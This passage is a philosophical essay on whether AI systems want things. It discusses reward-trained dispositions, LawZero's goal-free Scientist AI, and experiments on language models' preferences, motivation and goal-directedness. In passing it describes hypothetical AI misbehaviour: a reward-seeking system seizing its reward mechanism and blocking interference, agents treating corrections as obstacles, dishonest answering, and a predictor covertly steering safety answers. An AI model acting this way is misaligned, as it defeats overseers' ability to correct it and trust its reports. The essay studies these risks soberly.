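- One opens the gate whenever a gauge upstream passes three metres, and expects nothing at all.

Networks with different aims earn the same points as long as they all move the gate at the same times, so the points don't lead training to favor one over another. If the networks could also put a waterproof cover over the sensor, one that aimed to keep the sensor dry could use the cover and let the town flood, while one that aimed to keep the town dry would have no use for it.

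We can call a disposition a motivation if it favours actions because of what the system expects them to lead to. By this definition, the network that follows the gauge has a disposition to open the gate but no motivation, while the other networks each have a different motivation. Reward selects dispositions to act, but these need not aim at reward. Similarly, natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, partly by producing animals that wanted food and sex, but people now use contraception to have sex without having children.

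*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training and different behaviour later. It also warns about systems that aim at reward itself. If such a system could take control of the mechanism that issues its reward, its best strategy for maximising reward would be to do so and then stop anyone from interfering.

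Rewarding a system for telling the truth has a similar weakness. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a true answer from an honest one, which reports what the agent considers most probable. Developers can often check whether an answer is true, but they may have no access to what the agent believes, so they can't reward honesty directly. The paper shows that a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent gives true answers whenever it is honest. But rewarding true answers may produce an agent that is dishonest outside training. For example, an agent that says whatever its examiners will accept gives the same answers as an honest one as long as the examiners know the truth.

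The instruction in the engineer's loop is a line of text that anyone can read and change. A disposition learned from reward is stored in the same network weights as the model's knowledge, which makes it harder to find and describe. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. We could say that it wants to avoid the subject, or that it firmly expects an assistant to avoid it. If no evidence can shift that expectation, the two descriptions are equivalent, as with the lizard's fixed expectation of warmth.

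We could test this by giving the chatbot a transcript in which the assistant has already started explaining the recipe. A base model would tend to continue, because the transcript is evidence that this assistant discusses poisons, while a model with something more like a desire would stop.

### Knowledge and reward in separate parts

Some systems keep their knowledge separate from their reward. Dreamer, a family of learning programs by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns from experience both a world model and a component that predicts how much reward each situation will bring. It then uses the world model to simulate what would follow from its actions, and adjusts its policy to gain more predicted reward.

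If the engineer used such a program on the river, she could replace the component that predicts reward for a dry town with one that predicts reward for dry meadows. With the same knowledge of the river and no new experience of it, the program would learn through more practice in imagination to keep the gate shut for the farmer. It would need that practice because its old policy would still favour opening the gate. A system that calculated expected utilities afresh for every decision would switch at once.

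Separating the parts does not guarantee that the knowledge will suit a new goal. Although the knowledge does not determine the goal, the goal can affect which knowledge the system acquires. MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, also has a model and a reward predictor, but its model only has to help predict rewards, good moves and how well the program will do. A version trained to keep the town dry might never represent the hay on the meadows, so its model would be of little use if the reward were changed to saving the hay. Dreamer's model also learns to reconstruct what its sensors record, so it would be more likely to include the hay if a camera showed it.

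### Trying to leave motivation out

Developers who worry about the goals that reward may produce could try to build a system without reward. LawZero, a nonprofit with Bengio as its scientific director, has adopted the design principle that even deep understanding can be "disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds". The first section described the disinterested predictor in its proposed system, Scientist AI.

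*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that agency has three "pillars": intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. It argues that the loss-of-control dangers it describes require a system with all three. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities.

An ordinary base model would not be enough, because it learns to write as people write. When it reads a keeper's note that says "the gate is sound", it learns to produce similar notes. The Scientist AI would instead learn from the statement "The keeper wrote that the gate is sound", and would separately estimate whether the gate is sound. It would also consider other explanations for the note, such as that the keeper wanted to avoid an inspection. The predictor would then use the keeper's motive to explain the note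 rather than imitate it. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting text into such statements must achieve, but they do not yet give a complete method.

Their other main requirement is that nothing in training may depend on the effects of the predictor's answers. Training uses a fixed set of data, and developers may not even choose one version over another because it did better in use. They may record what happens after deployment, but only as data for training a later system. The predictor can still forecast the effects of publishing its own answers. Where several forecasts would each come true if published, separate code chooses between them by criteria that people can inspect. The ban on choosing versions by their effects may be hard to obey, since most developers will want to replace a predictor whose answers have served people badly.

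Even without such pressure, training might produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it would make some serious harm too likely, even with code that withholds risky answers. Their central result in 2026 is that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

We group the possible predictors by their error on the training objective. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group, before training has favoured some predictors over others. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that fraction.

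They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many wrong answers that fit together. Suppose a harmful plan has to pass ten safety checks, and one predictor in ten would wrongly pass it on any given check. If these errors are unrelated, only one predictor in ten billion would pass it on all ten. If training can multiply this fraction by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in ten million.

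The proof assumes a limit on C, so the dispute is about how large C and R are. The errors in the example might be related, since a network that had developed its own goal could get all ten checks wrong because of it. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would either show up in the predictor's explanations or require a pattern of errors that training penalises, and that nothing in training rewards the goal. They acknowledge that a network might still give coherent explanations while steering its answers on safety. Their argument gives reasonable grounds to expect fewer hidden goals than in a model trained for results, but how many fewer is an empirical question.

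LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test its assumptions, and says its argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or the safety of larger agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero is already working on such agents. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the same kind of mathematics could be used to build an agent with similar guarantees.

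### Whether long tasks require wanting

People build agents partly to get long and difficult jobs done. Some writers on AI risk argue that a system that succeeds at such jobs will want things in a purely behavioural sense, meaning that it will keep working towards an outcome whatever gets in the way.

Suppose a contractor is building a bridge. Her steel supplier goes bankrupt, the ground turns out to be soft, and the council refuses a permit. She could not have written a complete plan in advance, because a plan that allowed for just thirty yes-or-no surprises could need more than a billion branches. She has to deal with each obstacle as it comes and then return to building the bridge. A system that took up a new aim after every setback would rarely finish anything. On this argument, a system that reliably completes long jobs will want things in the behavioural sense, though they may not be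 the things its developers rewarded.

AI systems are completing longer tasks than they used to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long human experts take to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

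That is about two working days for an expert, at a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon at 80 per cent reliability is shorter. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so we can't tell how much further the best models go. The tasks all involve software, so they include obstacles like failed tests and broken tools, but not a supplier's bankruptcy. Still, a system that completes a two-day programming job has probably met many obstacles and returned to the task after each one. By the behavioural standard, it wanted a working program, at least while it was doing the job.

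A whole system can want something in this sense even if none of its parts does. As in Armstrong's argument from the oracle, a program could query a model at each stage for the action that would do most to get the bridge built, then carry out that action. The model might answer just as well if the program queried it for the action that would do most to prevent the bridge. Likewise, a company can pursue profit for decades even if most of its employees care only about their wages.

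LawZero's approach relies on this kind of separation. The predictor would have no goal concerning the bridge. That goal would be in the surrounding code, where people could read it. The long-task argument implies that the predictor and the code together would want the bridge in the behavioural sense, but it does not refute the design.

Which part of the system contains the aim of building the bridge matters little to someone whose house is in the way, but it matters more to anyone who has to correct the system. If the aim is in the program's question, changing the question changes the aim. To show that AI agents would resist correction, one would therefore have to show that they have an aim that persists after someone changes the instruction, and not only that they want things in the behavioural sense.

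Long tasks may make such an aim more likely. The program can't spell out every decision in its question, so the model has to work out which problems matter and when to try again. If developers reward the model for finishing whole jobs, training will favour networks that persist, and some of that persistence may become part of the network. Such a network might treat a new instruction as a new job, or as an obstacle to finishing the old one. Researchers can test this by changing the instruction halfway through a task.

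## What experiments show about language models' preferences and actions

Training may leave a language model with aims that nobody wrote into its instructions. Researchers can look for these aims by asking the model which of two outcomes it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and found that a model's choices formed a consistent ranking. The ranking could include preferences its developers presumably never intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

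### What a ranking of outcomes shows

In an experiment of this kind, the model reads descriptions of two outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas and saving one cockroach, and has to pick one. After thousands of choices, the researchers look for the utilities that fit them best. In a simple version of the statistics,

probability of picking i over j = Φ(uᵢ − uⱼ),

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the utilities of the two outcomes and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the utilities are equal, the model should pick each outcome half the time. If they differ by 1, it should pick the better one about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers also hold back some of the choices and check whether the utilities predict them.

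In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models from 2025 and 2026, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the held-back choices on average. The models also almost always preferred saving more members of a species or nationality to saving fewer.

Decision theorists construct utilities from preferences in much this way, so by their standard these models have utilities. But a model gives up nothing by answering, and its answers don't bring about any of the outcomes it ranks. A woman may rank the candidates in a foreign election consistently and never do anything to help any of them. A model might also rank outcomes by what it has learned about which ones people call better. That would be a belief about value, and a Humean would say it needn't come with any desire.

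### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A model that wants an outcome should do more to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by having each model write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The researchers wrote the prompts in pairs, with the sponsor promising an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking in one and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which piece of writing was better, without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

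The judges compared 8,400 pairs and declared a tie in just over half. In the rest, the piece written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is not detectably different from chance. The researchers also compared high-ranked outcomes with a baseline prompt in which the sponsor would fund healthcare at a children's hospital. The high-ranked outcomes won 48.6 per cent of the time (interval 45.7 to 51.4), again no detectable difference. A promise to save 1,000 lives did not lead to better work than a prompt that promised nothing.

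Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the models could write any better and whether the judges could tell good work from bad. They kept the hospital as the promised outcome and added an appeal to try as hard as possible. The piece written with the appeal won 76.8 per cent of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2 per cent. The models therefore had room to improve, and the judges could distinguish the better work.

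Models wrote worse work for harmful causes. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and compared the work models wrote for them with work written for a competition that had no sponsor. After they removed outright refusals, the work for a harmful cause won 40.5 per cent of the time.

Another possible explanation was that the high-ranked outcomes were not attractive enough. If so, the preferred outcome should have helped more when the gap in utility was larger. There was no steady trend, although the high-ranked side won 57.3 per cent of the time in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. This might be mostly because models wrote worse for the low-ranked side, as they do for harmful causes. The lowest-ranked policies included a total ban on abortion. Letting the models reason before writing their essays also made no difference.

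Stalnaker's definition implies that a model that wanted the high-ranked outcome and believed the prompt should have written better. These models may not have wanted the outcome, or they may not have believed the prompt. A model that thinks the sponsor is fictional will not expect better writing to make the outcome more likely, so it has no reason to try harder, however much it wants the outcome.

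Zhou and Ackerman can reply that harmful outcomes did affect the writing, although they appeared in the same kind of competition. This reply only partly succeeds, because a model trained to avoid weapons might write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, even if it treats the prompt as fiction.

We could test why the model writes worse by telling it that the harmful project will get the money if its essay loses. A model that wanted to stop the project would then write better, while one that just writes badly when a harmful subject is involved would still write badly.

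The study also has no human comparison. A professional translator who would much rather save pandas than cockroaches might translate a passage equally well whichever animal her work would save, because she always translates carefully. If people's work didn't vary with the promised outcome, the test would miss desires that people have.

Still, the result makes it harder to infer a model's desires directly from how it ranks outcomes. It fits Frankish's suggestion that a chatbot's one desire is to play the chat game, because a cooperative speaker says which outcome is better when asked, and tries harder when asked to. Zhou and Ackerman allow that models might pursue other preferences, or these same preferences in other settings. They did not test the most advanced models because of the cost, so the result may not hold for those.

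### Reported motivation

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a much closer connection between what models say and what they do. They asked five models to rate their motivation to do each of about 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. The models tended to rate tedious tasks low, such as counting to a billion, and tasks such as explaining computer code high. When the researchers asked again, the ratings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.88.

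In separate sessions, the researchers offered a model two tasks and told it to choose one and do it. It tended to choose the task it had rated higher. The researchers cut off the output once the model had chosen, so this part of the study shows only which task it picked. In other sessions, the models did the tasks and a judge scored the results. Reported motivation correlated with overall performance at 0.33 to 0.41, depending on how and when the researchers asked about motivation, and the correlation with apparent effort was similar.

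These results support Dennett's account, because someone who treats the models as preferring some tasks to others can predict their choices better than chance. But the ratings account for only a modest part of the variation in performance, about 16 per cent for a correlation of 0.4.

The ratings may also be forecasts of how well the model will do. A model that knows it can't count to a billion could give the task a low rating and then do it badly, without any feelings or desires about counting. Nahum and colleagues report some evidence that ability matters. The models' answers about different aspects of motivation fell into two groups, which they call "want" (interest, challenge and value) and "able" (mastery and fear). Both helped to predict the overall rating. The models also often explained low ratings by saying that a task was beyond them or unethical.

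If the ratings are forecasts, we would expect them to track performance, but why they also track choice needs further explanation. A model that predicts it will do well at one task and badly at another has no reason to choose the first unless it is inclined towards tasks it can do well. That inclination would count as a desire in the broad sense, though it might be only a trained tendency to be useful.

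The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. In most of their experiments, Nahum and colleagues compared one task with another, whereas Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed what success would bring about. Similarly, a person can prefer gardening to accounting but garden no better when a stranger offers to plant a tree in return.

Nahum and colleagues also tried adding a sentence or two before a task. Telling a model that the task was futile or meaningless reduced its effort and the quality of its work. The models may simply have been obeying, since one of these messages said there was "no point in trying hard". Promising a $1,000 reward raised the models' reported motivation, but motivating messages did not reliably improve their performance. In four of the five models, threatening a loss of money had more effect than promising a gain, as is often true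 of people.

The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and small models from the Llama and Mistral families. They are all from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may rate and choose tasks differently.

### Offers of money

Economists often study motivation by paying people to do dull tasks such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight such tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between February 2025 and March 2026. In some prompts they offered 50 cents for each correct answer, and in others they said there would be no payment. The models were right 68.6 per cent of the time with the offer and 68.1 per cent without it, a difference that was not significant. When the researchers told the model that it was a human participant, accuracy was 68.6 per cent with or without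 the offer.

Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote longer and better reports when told to try harder, and a model that reasons before answering can reason at greater or lesser length. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a language model has no effort to adjust because each question sets off a fixed process of computation. The payment experiment left models little room to adjust their effort, because it limited each answer to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), including any reasoning. Some of the tasks also left no room for improvement, such as the additions, which every model got right every time.

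It isn't surprising that the money made no difference, since a language model has nothing to spend it on. Anscombe's dog would ignore a banknote too, but it would still want the meat. The result is therefore little evidence about whether models want anything else. It does count against a simple version of the idea that a model playing a human being takes on human motives. We might expect a person paid 50 cents an answer to try harder than an unpaid one, but the models told they were people did equally well in both cases. The prompt also told them to be as accurate as possible, and that instruction may have affected their answers more than the role did.

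### Abilities that a model has but doesn't use

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't put its abilities to use. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They first measured a model's abilities on small tasks and used the results to estimate how well it could do on a larger one. They then calculated

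goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the model's actual average score on the larger task, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score the model would get if it fully used its abilities.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly off, so it needed several to get a good estimate. Suppose two random blocks make a 15-centimetre tower, and a model measures well enough to build a 17-centimetre one. If it builds a 16-centimetre tower, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower its skill allows. Unlike MacDermott's measure, this one can therefore be used to distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of interest.

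Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again. It then built a poor pair of towers without remeasuring. This is a little like Aristotle's drinker, who tells himself to leave the wine alone but drinks it anyway.

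The models ranked in roughly the same order on each of four tasks. With a few exceptions, the order was the same when the researchers knocked down a half-built tower to see whether the model would rebuild it. This partly answers the worry that language models are too unstable to have goals, because it suggests that each model has a lasting tendency to be more or less persistent in its tasks. But the prompt sets the goal in these tasks, so the results do not show that the model has a goal of its own.

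A low score may also mean that a model is pursuing another goal as well. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage them from taking a tenth measurement. The models pursued their goals to different degrees, and a test that checks only whether a system has a goal would miss those differences.

Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025, on models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the replies they were supposed to receive from the simulated blocks. These scores are probably out of date, because newer models can complete software tasks that take an expert many hours. Researchers could still use the method on any model whose abilities they can measure separately.

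### Stating the right action and taking another

AI researchers say that a model has a "knowing-doing gap" when it can work out what to do but does something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied the gap using games in which a model presses buttons that give different average rewards. In their illustration, red gave a reward of 0.5, green gave 0.3 and 0.24, blue gave 0.1, orange gave −0.5, and the model has not tried yellow. A greedy player would press red again, even though yellow might give a higher reward.

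A standard strategy is to give each button the score

average reward so far + c√(ln t / n),

where t is the number of presses so far, n is the number of times the player has pressed that button, and c sets how much the player values exploring. The player presses the button with the highest score. The second term is large for buttons it has rarely pressed, so it tries every button before settling on one.

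Schmied and colleagues tested Gemma 2, a family of small and medium-sized models that Google released in 2024. The models' written reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time, but even when the reasoning was correct, 64 per cent of their actions were greedy. Rewarding the models for their results in the game narrowed the gap between their reasoning and their actions.

Aristotle held that a person who completes practical reasoning acts at once unless something prevents him. These models could state the right conclusion and still press the wrong button, which counts against the view that a judgement about what to do is enough to produce the action. A defender could reply that a line of generated text is not a judgement, but would then need another way to tell which of a model's statements express its judgements.

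The models may have lacked skill rather than a desire to win. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that can write a correct program for solving a problem but make mistakes when they try to carry out its steps themselves. Having an outside program run the code avoids these mistakes. Such a model lacks skill, like a child who can recite the rules of long division but keeps getting the sums wrong.

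Some games also require a player to act at random. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who wants to be unpredictable should choose each move a third of the time. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model may know this and still be unable to choose randomly in the right proportions.

In other cases, the model may lack an intention. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes a test of models' decisions about cancer treatment. In 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the model mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but left it out of its decision. This often happened when the guidelines allowed two or three equally acceptable treatments. The model would list the right treatment and then ask for more information instead of choosing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate of these omissions, but only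 because it committed to a treatment more readily, often the wrong one.

A model's actions can also fail to match its measured beliefs when it plays for points against an opponent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models earned fewer points than they could have by making the best response to their own beliefs. This was true both of beliefs the models stated and of beliefs the researchers read from the models' internal activity. In decision-theoretic terms, the models did not maximise their expected points given those beliefs. They may have had a goal other than points, or the beliefs that guided their moves may have differed from the ones the researchers found.

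The gap between judgement and action is much smaller in some newer models. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models recognise that they need an outside tool and then use it. An ordinary version of Qwen3-235B judged correctly about 43 percentage points more often than it acted correctly. For a version that reasons before it acts, the difference was about 2 points. The extra reasoning apparently led the model to act on a judgement it had already made.

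Small models still often fail to act on correct reasoning. *PaperGuide* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on a button game. The model reasoned correctly in only 13.7 per cent of its turns, and in those turns it pressed the right button 41.6 per cent of the time. For a model the researchers trained themselves, the second figure was 50.3 per cent.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure the gap in longer tasks. A model that loses money running a shop may have failed to notice that demand was falling, or it may have noticed and kept ordering the same stock. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) argues that we can measure the loss from each kind of failure only by comparing the model with an ideal manager who has the same information. Some earlier studies used an ideal manager who knew things the model could not find out.

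### Looking inside a model that is pursuing a goal

A model that makes a bad move may be acting sensibly on a wrong picture of its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates this by combining tests of behaviour with measurements of a model's internal activity. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes on large grids with many walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring one direction.

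In one version, the model had to fetch a key to open a door that blocked its way, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it picked up the key in only 17 per cent of runs, so it mostly treated the key as a means of reaching the goal square. This is good evidence of a goal by the test of Kenton and colleagues, which is whether a system changes its behaviour when its actions have different effects.

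The useless key still had some influence, as 75 per cent of the model's bad moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys in games usually lead to progress. If so, a habit from training sometimes led the model away from the goal in the prompt.

The researchers then used a probe, a small program trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to predict whether each square of the grid contained a wall, open space, the model or the goal. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. On average, it placed both the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was worse at finding walls.

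On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been good moves on the map the probe recovered. Those mistakes may reflect false beliefs rather than the lack of a goal, just as a man who walks to a closed shop because he thinks it is open may still want butter. The finding therefore supports accounts such as Stalnaker's, in which we judge what an agent wants by what it does given its beliefs.

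We should treat the figure with some caution, because the model can move in only four directions and a bad move will sometimes suit a mistaken map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the recovered map, at about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent, so the map can't be exactly what guided the model. Arghal and colleagues think this is partly because the model represents only roughly where things are, while their method had to assign each one to a single square.

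Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned about what to do and 66.5 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The first probe's accuracy in recovering the map fell from 75 per cent before the reasoning to 60 per cent after it. The model may have shifted from representing where things were to representing what to do next, rather as a person turns from speculative to practical thought.

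But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used the information, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once. Fodor's account requires a representation that causes behaviour, and the experiment does not yet show that the recovered map does.

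The map also shows only where the goal square is, which a model told to avoid that square would need to represent too. To find something that works as a desire, researchers could give a model the same grid with opposite instructions, either to reach the square or to avoid it. They could then look for a difference in the model's internal activity and check whether changing that activity alone makes the model turn around.
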